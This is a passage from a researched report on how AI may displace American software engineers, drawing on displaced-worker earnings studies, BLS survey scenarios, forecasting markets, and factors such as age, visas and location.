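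With American unemployment near 4 percent, an engineer who loses a job now should face milder losses than one displaced in a downturn, although the market for software jobs has been weaker than the national rate suggests. Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs has found that companies historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do the same with AI, many of the people it displaces will lose their jobs when new ones are hardest to find.

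### Why pay does not bounce back

Suppose a bank lays off a developer who has maintained its payment system for twelve years. His knowledge of that system is a firm-specific skill, which no other employer will pay for. Programming is an occupational skill, which he can sell to any employer that needs software but not to one that hires him to manage office leases. The bank may also have paid more than other employers do for the same work. Each month he spends searching, he loses a month's pay and his knowledge of current tools becomes more outdated.

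A layoff can also lower other employers' opinion of an engineer. Center for Retirement Research's *Is Unemployment Worse for Black Workers?* describes a layoff as a signal of low productivity that often carries a wage penalty. When a whole workplace closes, employers learn nothing about any one worker from the job loss. *Skill Mismatch and the Costs of Job Displacement* (Neffke, Nedelkoska and Wiederhold, 2023) gives this as a reason to study closures. Software layoffs are rarely closures, and managers usually choose who goes. Estimates from closures could therefore understate the losses of an engineer chosen for a layoff of twenty people, though an employer would read less into a layoff of 10,000.

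Researchers estimate how much an employer affects pay by following people who change jobs. If workers of all kinds typically gain 15 percent on joining a firm and lose 15 percent on leaving it, the firm pays a premium of about 15 percent. In *Sources of displaced workers’ long-term earnings losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury used records that link American workers to their employers to study people displaced in the 2007–09 recession. Most of the lost earnings came from lower hourly pay, which recovered slowly if at all. Lost employer premiums explained only a small part of the fall in hourly pay.

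Researchers disagree about what causes these losses. Gulyas and Pytka attribute most of the wage loss after mass layoffs to the loss of a well-paying employer, according to *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's own Swedish data, moving to a lower-paying job matters mainly for workers with moderate losses. The workers who lose the most do so because they stop working for long periods.

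For engineers, the part of the pay loss that comes from losing a better-paying employer is probably larger than Lachowska and colleagues found for workers in general, because the biggest technology companies pay much more than hospitals or insurers do for similar programming. Engineers are also most likely to recover this part, since they can move back to a better-paying firm when hiring picks up. They can rebuild firm-specific skill with time in a new job. Lost occupational skill is the more serious danger, because if AI lowers the price of programming, an engineer can't recover the loss by finding a better employer.

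The standard method measures the pay gap between displaced engineers and similar colleagues who kept their jobs, so it would miss a fall in pay that affected both groups. If AI cut pay for programming by 10 percent everywhere, the percentage gap would stay the same, and researchers would report the usual loss from displacement even though both groups earned 10 percent less.

### Goldman Sachs's study of 20,000 careers

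In April 2026 the Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels looked specifically at people whose occupations were losing out to technology. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* that they used data on more than 20,000 Americans, one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and another in the 1980s, from the National Longitudinal Surveys, in which interviewers question the same people repeatedly over much of their lives.

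Mei and Rindels defined technology-disrupted occupations as those with the steepest technology-driven falls in employment in each decade since 1980. CHRO Association's *when tech replaces jobs the fallout can lasts years* describes these occupations as shrinking and heavy on routine work. Mei and Rindels compared people who lost jobs in them with people who lost jobs in steadier occupations and with people who never lost a job.

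This choice limits how far the results apply to software. An occupation that grew as technology made its workers more productive could not count as disrupted, however much the technology changed it. The study therefore estimates what happens to workers when technology shrinks their occupation, but not whether technology will shrink it. Computer programmers, whose numbers have fallen for 25 years, would probably count as disrupted, but software developers so far would not.

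People who lost jobs in disrupted occupations took about a month longer to find new ones than other displaced workers, and their loss of real pay on reemployment was more than 3 percent larger. Many moved to more routine work that required less analysis and less contact with people, because the technology that removed their old jobs had also made their skills less valuable.

Over the ten years after they lost their jobs, technology-displaced workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. If all three start at $100,000 and the never-displaced worker's pay rises to $125,000, the other displaced worker reaches about $120,000 and the technology-displaced worker about $115,000, which is 8 percent less than the never-displaced worker earns. About half of the loss therefore comes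 from losing a job at all, and the other half from losing it in an occupation that technology was shrinking.

These losses are much smaller than the 25 percent in Pennsylvania, partly because the two studies cover different people. Jacobson and colleagues studied only workers with long service in a declining region. Goldman followed people from early in their careers, when they change jobs often and have less to lose. Engineers who change employers every few years are more like Goldman's group, while a developer with twelve years at one bank is more like the Pennsylvania workers.

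For jobs lost in a recession, the gap in time unemployed between workers displaced by technology and other displaced workers widened by roughly three weeks. The gaps in the risk of becoming unemployed again and in the risk of leaving the labour force each widened by five percentage points. People displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 also built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later, and were less likely to be married at any given age.

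Retraining seems to have helped. Workers who took a vocational or technical programme within three years of losing their jobs had about two percentage points more wage growth over the decade and were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. People who enrol may be more determined or better off than people who don't, so the programmes may explain only part of the difference.

A larger obstacle to applying this to engineers is that they already hold the jobs that earlier generations retrained for. Wallace, in *Losing your job to AI doesn’t just lead to unemployment*, quotes Mei and Rindels as explaining that retrained workers tended to move up into jobs that need advanced skills and complement information technology. For a typist in 1990, that could mean learning to work with databases. The next step up for engineers is not obvious. Supervising AI systems is the most likely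 candidate, but probably not for everyone who now writes code.

In a separate October report, Goldman listed 25 occupations that technology hit hard. According to *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*, a Chinese news article by 赵 on that report, the list includes photo processors, typists, telephone operators, travel agents and bank tellers. Employment in the 25 occupations fell by an average of 25 percent within five years of the technology shock, and by almost 60 percent for photo processors. The listed occupation closest to a software job is computer operator.

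Most of these occupations shrank because people left or lost their jobs faster than before. The yearly rate of departures rose in 19 of the 25, by 3.8 percentage points on average, while the hiring rate fell in 13, by only 0.7 points on average. In AI-exposed occupations, including software, the pattern so far is nearly the reverse, because the shortfall of young workers that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found came from reduced hiring.

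Studies of displaced workers leave out beginners who were never hired, the group that AI seems to have affected most. The closest evidence on them comes from research on people who graduate during recessions. Manning and Aguirre cite two such studies, by Kahn and by Oreopoulos and colleagues, as evidence that new entrants can suffer lasting earnings losses. A computer science graduate who spent 2023 working in a coffee shop may have a similar loss without ever having been laid off.

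In late October, Mei reported the first figures on people displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025. They too took about a month longer than other displaced workers to find a job, and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after losing their old one. Mei describes these effects as comparable in size to those of earlier technologies. The result is early, since only people who lost their jobs by about autumn 2025 could be observed for a full year. The figures presumably also include people dismissed for reasons other than AI, such as weak sales. Still, the result is consistent with Ahn and Carollo's finding that job-finding rates fell more for exposed workers.

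### Moving up and moving down

What displaced workers do next affects their earnings for many years. Neffke and colleagues showed this with German social security records from 1975 to 2010. They matched each of 12,160 people who lost their jobs when a workplace closed with a "statistical twin" who did not. Each twin had the same occupation, education level, sector, sex and region (East or West Germany), and similar age, experience and pay growth.

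Neffke and colleagues used a survey of 20,000 German employees to estimate what 263 occupations require. They then gave every possible move between occupations two scores, both in years of education. Skill shortage is what the worker would have to learn for the new job, and skill redundancy is what the worker knows but would no longer use. An engineer who becomes a project manager probably has some of each, because she must learn to handle budgets and clients and stops writing code. They call this reskilling. If she took a clerical job instead, she would have plenty of redundancy and little shortage, which they call downskilling. Upskilling involves plenty of shortage and little redundancy, and a lateral move involves little of either.

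A quarter of the displaced workers changed occupation immediately, compared with fewer than 3 percent of their twins. Of those who changed, 36 percent moved up and 35 percent moved down.

| Next job | Fall in earnings in the first year | Back to the twin's level within 15 years? |
|---|---|---|
| Same occupation | 11.6% | No |
| Upskilling | 33.1% | Yes, after about seven years |
| Reskilling | 33.5% | No |
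| Lateral | 45.2% | No |
| Downskilling | 45.4% | No |

Over 15 years, people who moved down earned an average of 22.4 percent less than before, while those who moved up earned 8.9 percent less and those who stayed in their occupation earned 8.7 percent less. Those who moved up lost far more at first than those who stayed but overtook them after about four years, so the two averages are almost equal. On the median developer's pay, a 22.4 percent loss would be about $30,000 a year and an 8.7 percent loss about $12,000.

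The gap came from lower daily pay, not fewer days worked. People who moved down found work about as quickly as the others, but it paid less.

The people who moved up may have lost less because they were more able to begin with. Neffke and colleagues reweighted the groups so that they had the same characteristics before the job loss, and most of the difference in losses remained. However, reweighting can only correct for characteristics in the records, which don't include ambition. Some of the upskillers also went back to college, and the share with a degree rose from 6.2 to 9 percent within three years. Those courses may have helped them recover, or may reflect the kind of people they were.

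The sample is very different from the software workforce. Only 6.8 percent had a university degree, while 83 percent had vocational training. Almost two-thirds worked in the former East Germany. The records also exclude anyone with a gap of more than six years in employment, which removes some of the worst outcomes.

The more important difference is in how safe it is to stay in the same occupation. Staying was fairly safe for a German metalworker whose factory closed, because other factories wanted the same skills for about the same pay. An engineer can count on that only while demand for software engineers holds up. Magrini found that about half of American engineers who leave a job take another in software, and for now that probably leads to the smallest losses. If AI takes over much of the coding, the engineers who stay will also have skills they no longer use, and their losses could become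 similar to those of the people who moved down.

The results are discouraging for some of the jobs engineers most often consider, such as general office work, which would leave their most valuable skill unused. The German evidence links lasting losses more strongly to unused skills than to the need to learn new ones. By this reasoning, a former engineer who automates an insurer's claims department should recover much better than one who processes claims there, because she still uses what she knows, even though she has to learn insurance.

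### Whether a degree protects

Most engineers are graduates, and economists disagree about whether graduates lose more or less than other workers after a layoff. Braga (2018), in *Earnings dynamics*, found that more educated workers suffer greater wage losses. According to Manning and Aguirre, people with a bachelor's degree lost 20 percent and high school dropouts 3 percent. In Braga's model, experience raises pay more for educated workers than for others. Employers also judge ability partly from education and partly from past displacement, so a layoff can lower their opinion of a graduate.

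Athey and colleagues found that less educated workers in Sweden lost more at every age. They compared people whose workplaces closed with similar people whose workplaces did not. On average, annual earnings fell by 24 percent at first, and about a third of that loss remained after ten years.

Their method looks for the workers who lose most without deciding in advance which traits matter. A computer program repeatedly splits the workers into smaller groups by traits such as age, industry and local population, choosing splits that separate large losses from small ones. It builds many of these trees of splits and averages their results. To avoid mistaking flukes for patterns, the researchers predicted losses only for workers whose data the program had not yet used.

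The two findings can both be right, because Braga measured wages and Athey and colleagues measured annual earnings, counting people without work as earning nothing. Suppose displaced graduates take a 20 percent pay cut and 95 percent of them find work. As a group they earn 76 percent of what they did before (0.8 × 0.95). If dropouts take a pay cut of only 3 percent but just 70 percent find work, they earn about 68 percent (0.97 × 0.7). Dropouts then lose a larger share of their total earnings, even though graduates take the larger pay cut. The employment rates are invented, but in Athey and colleagues' data the biggest losses do come from not working.

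The country may matter too, because Swedish unions negotiate pay for most of the workforce. This narrows the gap between well and badly paid jobs, so a Swedish graduate has less to lose from a worse employer than an American graduate does. But graduates also did better in Goldman's American data, where younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in cumulative earnings over ten years as other workers displaced by technology. Goldman also measured earnings, so this finding is compatible with Braga's.

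The most likely outcome for displaced engineers is therefore a large pay cut and a fairly low risk of lasting unemployment. An engineer earning $136,000 can lose much more pay than most graduates can, and the German pattern of losing pay but not days at work probably applies to many engineers.

Age and schooling are poor predictors of how much any one person will lose. Within almost every combination of the two in Sweden, a quarter of displaced workers lost more than 30 percent of their earnings and another quarter lost less than 15 percent. Even among people who lost their jobs in the same closure, the tenth whom the method rated most vulnerable lost 40 percent, while the least vulnerable tenth lost 12 percent. VoxEU (2025), a summary of German research, likewise reports that older and less educated workers lose more on average but that these traits have limited power to predict a worker's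 loss. *Age and the U-Shaped Cost of Job Loss* (Bartal, Becard and Bertheau, 2024) found that young workers, like old ones, lose more than those in mid-career.

### Telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, operating a telephone switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the national telephone network, which let callers dial numbers themselves. Because cities switched over at different times, James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross could study the consequences in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) by comparing cities that had just lost their operators with cities that still had them.

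The switch eliminated most operators' jobs, but it did not lower the employment of the young women who came after them. Later cohorts found other work, some as typists and secretaries and some in lower-paid service jobs such as waitressing. Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used genealogical records to follow them from one census to the next, because many had changed their surnames on marrying. Ten years later, former operators were more likely than similar women in other cities to have stopped working, and those who still worked were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

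The case is encouraging for people who are still at school. An occupation can collapse without leaving the next generation short of jobs if other work is growing and young people can see early enough which occupation to avoid. Today's computer science graduates are in a position between those students and displaced engineers. They haven't had a software career to lose, but they have already spent four years preparing for one, unlike the young women who would otherwise have become operators.

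Engineers differ from telephone operators in ways that should help them. An operator's job was almost entirely connecting calls, whereas engineers not only write code but also decide what to build and take responsibility for the result. AT&T was also a single company that could switch an entire city to automatic dialing at once, while thousands of separate employers decide how to use AI in software.

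Displaced software engineers may have worse alternatives than telephone operators did. When a city's switchboards closed, its offices still needed typists, and machines would not take over typing for another half-century. The office jobs closest to software, however, are highly exposed to AI. Most operators also expected to leave paid work within a few years to marry, while engineers usually expect a career of about 40 years, so an engineer who loses a job halfway through has much more time to accumulate losses.

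### French workers in the 1990s technology boom

In the late 1990s, information technology companies in France, as elsewhere, hired many skilled workers at high pay, and then the boom ended. Johan Hombert and Adrien Matray used French employment records to follow people who started their careers in the sector during those years and compare them with similar people who started in other sectors at the same time.

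The technology workers' wages started about 5 percent higher than the comparison group's but were about 6 percent lower fifteen years later. If the gap closed and reversed at a steady pace, the early advantage and the later loss nearly cancelled out over the 15 years, but the workers were left with lower pay for the rest of their careers.

Hombert and Matray argue that the gap arose because the skills people learned in the boom went out of date quickly. Layoffs after the crash don't account for it. Unlike the other losses, this one can therefore affect workers who never lose a job. It is also the case closest to today's engineers, who work in the same industry and went through a similar hiring boom in 2021 and 2022. Someone who joined a technology company then and spent three years learning to do by hand what an AI agent now does in minutes has a similar problem, whether or not they keep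 their job.

The parallel is weaker for the years after the French boom, when employers still needed people to write software, so workers with outdated skills could learn newer languages and tools and stay in the occupation. A 6 percent loss remained after workers had had 15 years to adapt this way. Engineers whose skills AI makes obsolete can also learn to use the new tools, and many have. But their loss will stay that small only if employers still need about as many people to write software with the new tools, as they did with the newer programming languages of the 2000s.

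## How many engineers could become unemployable

Most people in the studies of lost earnings found another job, even if it paid less. Some displaced engineers may never find one, but no economist, executive or forecaster appears to have published a model that estimates how many. The closest forecasts cover something else, such as job titles, tasks or total employment.

If 30 percent of American software engineers lost their jobs and then fared like other displaced workers in official data, roughly 255,000 would be without work when the government next surveyed them. Far fewer would be unemployable in the strict sense of wanting work but remaining unable to get any job.

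### What executives, forecasters and economists predict

In February 2026, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, said the job title of software engineer could be gone by the end of the year and that the change would be painful for many people (Fortune, 2026). He did not estimate how many engineers would lose work or explain how he reached his prediction. A job title can disappear without anyone losing work, as happened when employers retitled programmers as developers. Employers were still advertising for software engineers in October.

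The same month, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted "human-level performance on most if not all professional tasks" within 12 to 18 months, according to the computer scientist and writer Newport. That means between February and August 2027. The prediction is about what AI will be able to do. To work out how many engineers would become unemployable, one would also have to estimate how many firms will use the AI, how many engineers they will dismiss and how many of those will find other work. Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs has the same limitation. Newport adds that some AI executives have since begun to back away from such predictions.

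Some software professionals worry instead about mid-level engineers who joined during the long hiring boom and may lack the fundamentals. This was the main concern at a retreat held by the consultancy Thoughtworks, according to a summary quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). Participants described these engineers as the bulk of the industry and "genuinely difficult" to retrain. If they are the bulk of the 2.5 million engineers, they number more than 1.25 million, but the summary contains no data, and someone who is hard to retrain may still be easy to employ. Payroll records so far show job losses among the youngest developers and growth among older ones. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of AI-driven mass layoffs in software but accept that individual careers may be rocky.

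Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* pools the judgements of a few dozen people on each question rather than using a model of the job market. On December 5, 2026, its median forecast was for 6.7 percent fewer software developers in 2030 than in 2025, and 10.4 percent fewer in 2035. The middle half of the 2035 distribution runs from a fall of 31.8 percent to a rise of 4.9 percent. Firms could reduce the number of developers by 10 percent over ten years without layoffs, by not replacing everyone who leaves.

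Another of the site's forecasts is closer to the strict sense of "unemployable", although it covers all American workers. It is for the long-term unemployment rate, which is normally the share of the labour force that has been looking for work for 27 weeks or more. The rate was about 1 percent when the forecasts began, and the median forecast is 2.8 percent for 2030 and 3.9 percent for 2035. If engineers matched the 2035 forecast, about 98,000 of 2.5 million would have been looking for that long.

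These forecasts change considerably. Metaculus gave 6.1 percent for 2035 in a summary of its first round. Long-term unemployment figures also exclude discouraged workers, who have given up looking for work. One forecaster, Ľuboš Saloky, expects total American employment to be roughly 11 percent lower by 2035 once these workers are included.

Economists also expect many of the job losses to fall outside the unemployment figures. In the survey reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, the median economist expected unemployment of 5 to 6 percent in 2030 whether progress was slow or rapid, with further losses taking the form of early retirement and people giving up looking for work. If that is right, a count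 of unemployed engineers could miss many of those who lose their jobs. The survey has no separate forecast for engineers.

On Manifold, where people bet play money, *When will American software engineers start to face significant disemployment?* sets the threshold at a halving of the number of engineers, a halving of their median pay from its 2021 peak after inflation, or an equivalent mixture. In January 2025, traders put the chance of this happening before 2030 at about one in three. The rest went to "2030 or later", which presumably includes never. The threshold could be met without any engineer losing their job if pay fell far enough.

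A second question on Manifold is when the median engineer working today will be "unemployable due to AI". Manifold lists no probability for it. Taken literally, this would mean that at least half of today's engineers could not get a job, a far more extreme outcome than a halving of engineering jobs, since most people who lose a job find another.

### What would show that someone is unemployable

Fortune (2025) reported that highly educated students were finding themselves "unemployable" while employers waited to see what AI could do. The word is used loosely here to mean that these graduates could not get the jobs they had prepared for. Most will presumably find other work.

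Unemployability in the strict sense is hard to establish, because researchers would need to know that an engineer has kept looking for work for years and that nobody in any occupation will hire her. Three kinds of evidence come close to showing this, but each has problems.

A job search of more than six months is the easiest sign of unemployability to measure. In August 2025, 504,000 of the 1,975,000 unemployed American managers and professionals had been looking for 27 weeks or more, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If the same share, about a quarter, applied to the 76,000 developers who were unemployed in 2025, about 19,000 had been looking for that long, or 0.8 percent of all developers in the labour force. But some people who search that long are still employable. Daniel DePaolo looked for about seven months before he was hired as a shuttle driver.

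Leaving the labour force is more ambiguous. A 58-year-old developer who stops looking may have retired by choice or given up after 300 rejections. The household survey includes a question on whether people outside the labour force want a job, but it doesn't track them for years. Payroll and tax records can cover the same people for decades, but they don't show whether someone with no earnings wants to work. A good count would have to link the two, and none of the main American sources does.

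An engineer who spends years in lower-paid work still has a job, so those years are evidence of unemployability only in the loose sense of lacking a comparable job. Whether a job counts as comparable depends on the pay loss that researchers choose as the cut-off. The engineer who became a project manager at 70 percent of her old pay lacks a comparable job if the cut-off is a 25 percent loss, but has one if it is 40 percent.

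The two senses can give very different numbers. Metaculus forecasters expect new American graduates in 2035 to have an unemployment rate of 10.5 percent and an underemployment rate of 55.8 percent. (Underemployed usually means working in a job that doesn't require a degree.) They already forecast 45 percent underemployment for 2027, so most of the 2035 figure comes from a problem that graduates have now.

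### The official survey and three scenarios

Every second January, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks adults in the household survey whether they were displaced from a job in the previous three calendar years. The main results cover people who had held the lost job for at least three years. *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) counts 3.3 million of them for 2023–25, 746,000 more than in the previous survey. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of them had a job, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent were out of the labour force.

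The table applies those shares to the 2.5 million software developers that TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University, reports for February 2026. The proportions displaced are assumptions, and the results are rounded to the nearest 5,000.

| Engineers displaced | Have a job again | Unemployed | Out of the labour force | Total not working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (250,000) | 165,000 | 45,000 | 40,000 | 85,000 |
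| 30% (750,000) | 495,000 | 135,000 | 120,000 | 255,000 |
| 60% (1,500,000) | 990,000 | 275,000 | 235,000 | 510,000 |

Even the first scenario, in which 10 percent of engineers are displaced within three years, would be unusual. About 6.3 million Americans were displaced in 2021–23, however long they had held their jobs. That is nearly 4 percent of the labour force, less than half the rate in the scenario. Roughly a quarter of Metaculus forecasts for 2035 are at least as pessimistic as the 30 percent scenario, but they are forecasts of the net fall in jobs, some of which would come from unfilled vacancies. Displacing 60 percent would be worse than the collapse of photo processing, which lost half of its jobs between 2010 and 2015 according to a Metaculus forecaster, or almost 60 percent in five years according to Goldman.

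Any of these scenarios would show up in the official unemployment rate. If the newly unemployed joined the 76,000 developers already out of work, and everyone who found a job had left software, the developer unemployment rate would rise from 3.3 percent to about 5 percent in the first scenario, 11 percent in the second and 26 percent in the third.

In 2025 the unemployment rate for software developers was one percentage point below the 4.3 percent rate for all workers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the rate was much higher in two small related occupations, at 10.6 percent for web developers and 7.1 percent for software testers. Those rates represent only 8,000 and 5,000 people, too few to infer much about engineers in general.

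### Why the people not working are not all unemployable

The 34 percent of displaced workers without a job in January 2026 include people who had lost their jobs a few weeks earlier. If job losses were spread evenly over the three years, a sixth of the workers lost their jobs in the last six months. If half of that group were still without work in January, they would account for about 8 of the 34 percentage points, and few of them would have had a fair chance to find a job.

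Many others have retired. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024), which covers the previous survey, only 8.8 percent of displaced workers aged 25 to 54 had left the labour force, compared with 28.6 percent of those aged 55 to 64 and 52.5 percent of those aged 65 or over. People aged 55 and older were 37 percent of the displaced but about 72 percent of those who had left the labour force. Some of those who left would have kept working if they had kept their jobs, some had given up on finding another, and others were a year or two from retirement anyway. Some of the younger ones had gone back to study or were looking after children.

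The survey also covers mostly people who didn't write software, and only those with three years or more in the job, so it would leave out engineers who change employers often. In the 2024 survey, 68.7 percent of all displaced workers had jobs, compared with 65.7 percent of the long-serving ones, so about 71 percent of those with shorter service had found work.

The survey is a poor measure of what happens when many similar people lose their jobs at once. Between the last two surveys, the number of displaced workers rose by more than a quarter and the share back at work hardly changed, but those workers came from every occupation in a labour force of about 170 million. Hundreds of thousands of displaced engineers would be applying for a much narrower set of jobs.

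### How much the reemployment rate matters

The national rate has been fairly steady, at 65.2 percent in January 2022, 65.7 percent in January 2024 and 66.1 percent in January 2026. Even in January 2020, when jobs were plentiful, it was only about 70 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Rates differ much more between groups of workers. The next table replaces the 66.1 percent with January 2024 rates for groups that resemble engineers in some respect.

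| Group whose reemployment rate is used | Rate | 10% displaced | 30% displaced | 60% displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 to 54 | 74.5% | 65,000 | 190,000 | 385,000 |
| Professional occupations | 71.9% | 70,000 | 210,000 | 420,000 |
| All long-serving workers, January 2026 | 66.1% | 85,000 | 255,000 | 510,000 |
| Position or shift abolished | 57.9% | 105,000 | 315,000 | 630,000 |
| Information industry | 47.1% | 130,000 | 395,000 | 795,000 |

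The last three columns give the number of engineers not working. The professional rate, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Long-tenured displaced workers by occupation of lost job and employment status* (2024), matches engineers' occupation most closely, but it includes nurses and teachers, who usually find work easily. Managers and people in business and financial jobs did far worse, with 55.9 percent back at work and a quarter unemployed, which is a bad sign for engineers who hope to move into those jobs.

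The rate for abolished positions may be the most relevant, because software layoffs rarely close a whole workplace. But older workers were more likely than others to have their positions abolished, so retirement explains part of the lower rate.

The 47.1 percent figure for the information industry deserves little weight. It represents 111,000 people, but the survey covers only about 60,000 households nationwide, so the figure is based on roughly fifty respondents. Chance alone could move it by more than ten percentage points in either direction. The industry also extends well beyond software, and more than a third of its displaced workers had left the labour force.

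The number of engineers not working roughly doubles from the best rate in the table to the worst, but it grows sixfold if the share displaced rises from 10 to 60 percent. How many engineers lose their jobs therefore matters more than how well each does afterwards, at least if the two are independent.

Magrini found that about half of the engineers who move take another software job. If the same is true of the 66 percent who find work, and AI halved software openings but left other hiring unchanged, the share who find work would drop to about 50 percent, assuming nobody who missed out on a software job found something else. The 30 percent scenario would then leave 380,000 engineers without work instead of 255,000. If other white-collar openings also halved, the share would be 33 percent and the number without work about 500,000. Both numbers are probably too high because some people would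 take jobs outside offices, but they still show why AI that affects software alone would do much less harm than AI that affects all office work at once.

The speed of displacement also affects how many engineers become unemployable. Displacing 750,000 engineers over ten years means 75,000 a year, fewer than the 106,100 annual openings that the Bureau projects for developers and testers. Displacing them over two years means 375,000 a year. This comparison makes slow displacement look easier to absorb than it would be, because whatever caused the layoffs would also reduce the openings. Slow displacement would still give people time to move into new jobs one at a time.

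### From not working to unemployable

The estimate depends more on the definition of "unemployable" than on the number of layoffs or the reemployment rate. In the 30 percent scenario, 750,000 engineers are displaced. If unemployable means having searched for more than six months without success, a low estimate is 35,000. This takes the 18.3 percent who are unemployed and assumes that a quarter of them have searched that long, as among unemployed managers and professionals generally. The share searching that long may be higher, because workers who lose long-held jobs often search longer than people who resigned or have just left university.

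Counting every displaced engineer without a job as unemployable gives 255,000. Adding those who find work but earn less than before gives about 500,000. The larger figure relies on Lichtenberg, who reported that only 49 percent of displaced workers who went from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before. If that share held for everyone who found work, two-thirds of the displaced would either have no job or earn less. This larger count uses a very loose test, since it treats a one-dollar pay cut the same as a 50 percent cut.

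The number of strictly unemployable engineers could be well below 35,000, because many people still find work after searching for six months. It could also be higher, because the estimate leaves out people who want a job but have stopped looking. Nobody knows how many of the long-term searchers would still be without work after five years.

Most engineers would become strictly unemployable only if employers outside offices stopped hiring too. An engineer who can't get a desk job can still apply to drive a bus, wait on tables or train as a nurse. Metaculus forecasters expect nearly 12 percent more registered nurses in 2035 than in 2025, and only slightly fewer construction workers and restaurant servers. A healthy 35-year-old willing to take any job should find one, though it may pay a third of the old salary. A 61-year-old with a bad back and thirty years of database work has a much weaker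 chance, as does anyone who can't leave a town with few employers.

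## Who is left behind and what they are owed

No study appears to have followed a large group of American software engineers for years after a layoff, so there is no direct evidence of which ones never recover. Research on displaced workers in general offers some hints, the clearest of which are about age.

### Older engineers and ageing skills

Manning and Aguirre cite Farber, who found that displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find new work than those aged 35 to 44. They also cite Couch and Placzek, who found that older workers lost more than twice as much in earnings as younger ones. Older people who lose a job are less likely to retrain, move or change occupation, often for good reason. A 30-year-old who spends two years retraining has more than 30 years to earn back the cost, while a 58-year-old has perhaps seven.

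Software engineers face an extra problem because their skills date quickly. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, compared American job advertisements from 2007 and 2019, matching them by employer, occupation and city. They called a skill new if at least 1,000 advertisements listed it in 2019 and it had been absent, or at least 20 times rarer, in 2007. In 2019, 47 percent of advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs listed a new skill, compared with 29 percent for all jobs. About 16 percent of the computer and mathematical advertisements from 2007 listed a skill that had almost vanished by 2019, such as Adobe Flash.

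Employers wanted new skills from experienced people too. In technical fields, about 41 percent of advertisements asked for a new skill, for beginners and for people with 12 years' experience alike. In other fields, the share was 29 percent for beginners and 24 percent for people with four or more years' experience.

Deming and Noray use a simple model of what this could do to a career. Pay depends on how much a worker has learned and how much of it is still useful:

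pay ∝ (H + a × years) × (1 − Δ)^years

Suppose a software engineer leaves university with skills worth 100 and learns another 10 each year. If 2 percent of her job's tasks are new each year, her pay rises from 100 to 163 after ten years and 200 after twenty. If 5 percent are new, her pay is 120 after ten years and 108 after twenty, so it peaks in mid-career although she never stops learning.

Survey data seemed to fit the model. Computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45 percent more than other graduates early in their careers, but only 33 percent more by age 50.

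That finding has not held up well. *College Majors and Earnings Growth* (Choi, Kinsler and colleagues, 2025) linked the same survey to employers' earnings records and followed each person for about 18 years. In these records, the earnings of computer science and engineering graduates grew as fast as those of most other graduates, or faster. The original finding came from comparing older people with younger people over a short period. If graduates of the 1990s started with a premium of 33 percent and kept it, while recent graduates start with 45 percent, such a comparison will show the premium shrinking with age even though no graduate's premium has shrunk.

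Choi and colleagues accept that technical skills change fast, so most people with these degrees must have kept up or moved into work where keeping up mattered less. Deming and Noray mention a study of programmers after Apple stopped supporting Flash. Demand for Flash skills collapsed, but the programmers' pay did not fall, because they quickly learned other tools. But the earnings records stop in 2019, before AI could do much of the work those programmers switched to.

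At least until recently, engineers could grow old in software without their careers suffering. But someone who has maintained one system for twenty years may struggle to find work after a layoff if job advertisements require tools they have never used. Payroll records so far show employment growing among older developers, so this difficulty doesn't imply that they are likely to be laid off.

### Savings, visas and small towns

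Savings let unemployed people keep searching instead of taking the first offer, according to research by Chetty that Manning and Aguirre cite. They also cite Figueiredo and colleagues, who found that losing a job cut the chance of holding a permanent one by 19 percent within a year and by 12 percent after five years. Lump-sum payments reduced this effect, and did so twice as much for people short of cash.

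Developers as a group have healthy savings, but that does not help an engineer who is two years out of university with student loans, or one who took half her pay in shares of a start-up that failed. None of these studies counts engineers in these situations.

An engineer on an H-1B visa, the main American work visa for graduates in specialised jobs, can run out of time to find work before she runs out of savings. Since 2017 the rules have given these workers up to 60 days, or about eight and a half weeks, after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change their visa status or leave the country. Among unemployed people from professional occupations in 2025, half had been looking for more than nine and a half weeks. This does not mean that half of visa holders would miss the deadline, because such counts overrepresent long searches. Still, the deadline forces even a well-paid engineer with savings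 to take almost any offer from an employer willing to sponsor her, as someone without savings would.

There is almost no evidence on what happens to unemployed engineers who leave the United States. *The Tech Job Market for Laid-Off Workers Is Different This Time* (2026), from the newsletter The Default State, relays reports that engineers returning to India and other home countries face hiring freezes and fewer mid-level jobs, but it gives no figures. American surveys cover only people living in the United States, so the official unemployment rate for developers falls slightly when an unemployed engineer moves abroad.

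Location matters for citizens too. Moretti and Yi, whom Manning and Aguirre cite, found that people who lost their jobs when firms closed did better at finding work if they were in larger labour markets. The effect was strongest for graduates and people with specialised skills, which describes most engineers. Remote work should help an engineer in a small town, but remote software jobs attract far more applicants than they did in 2021. No study seems to have measured the net effect for engineers.

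### Freelancers in other countries

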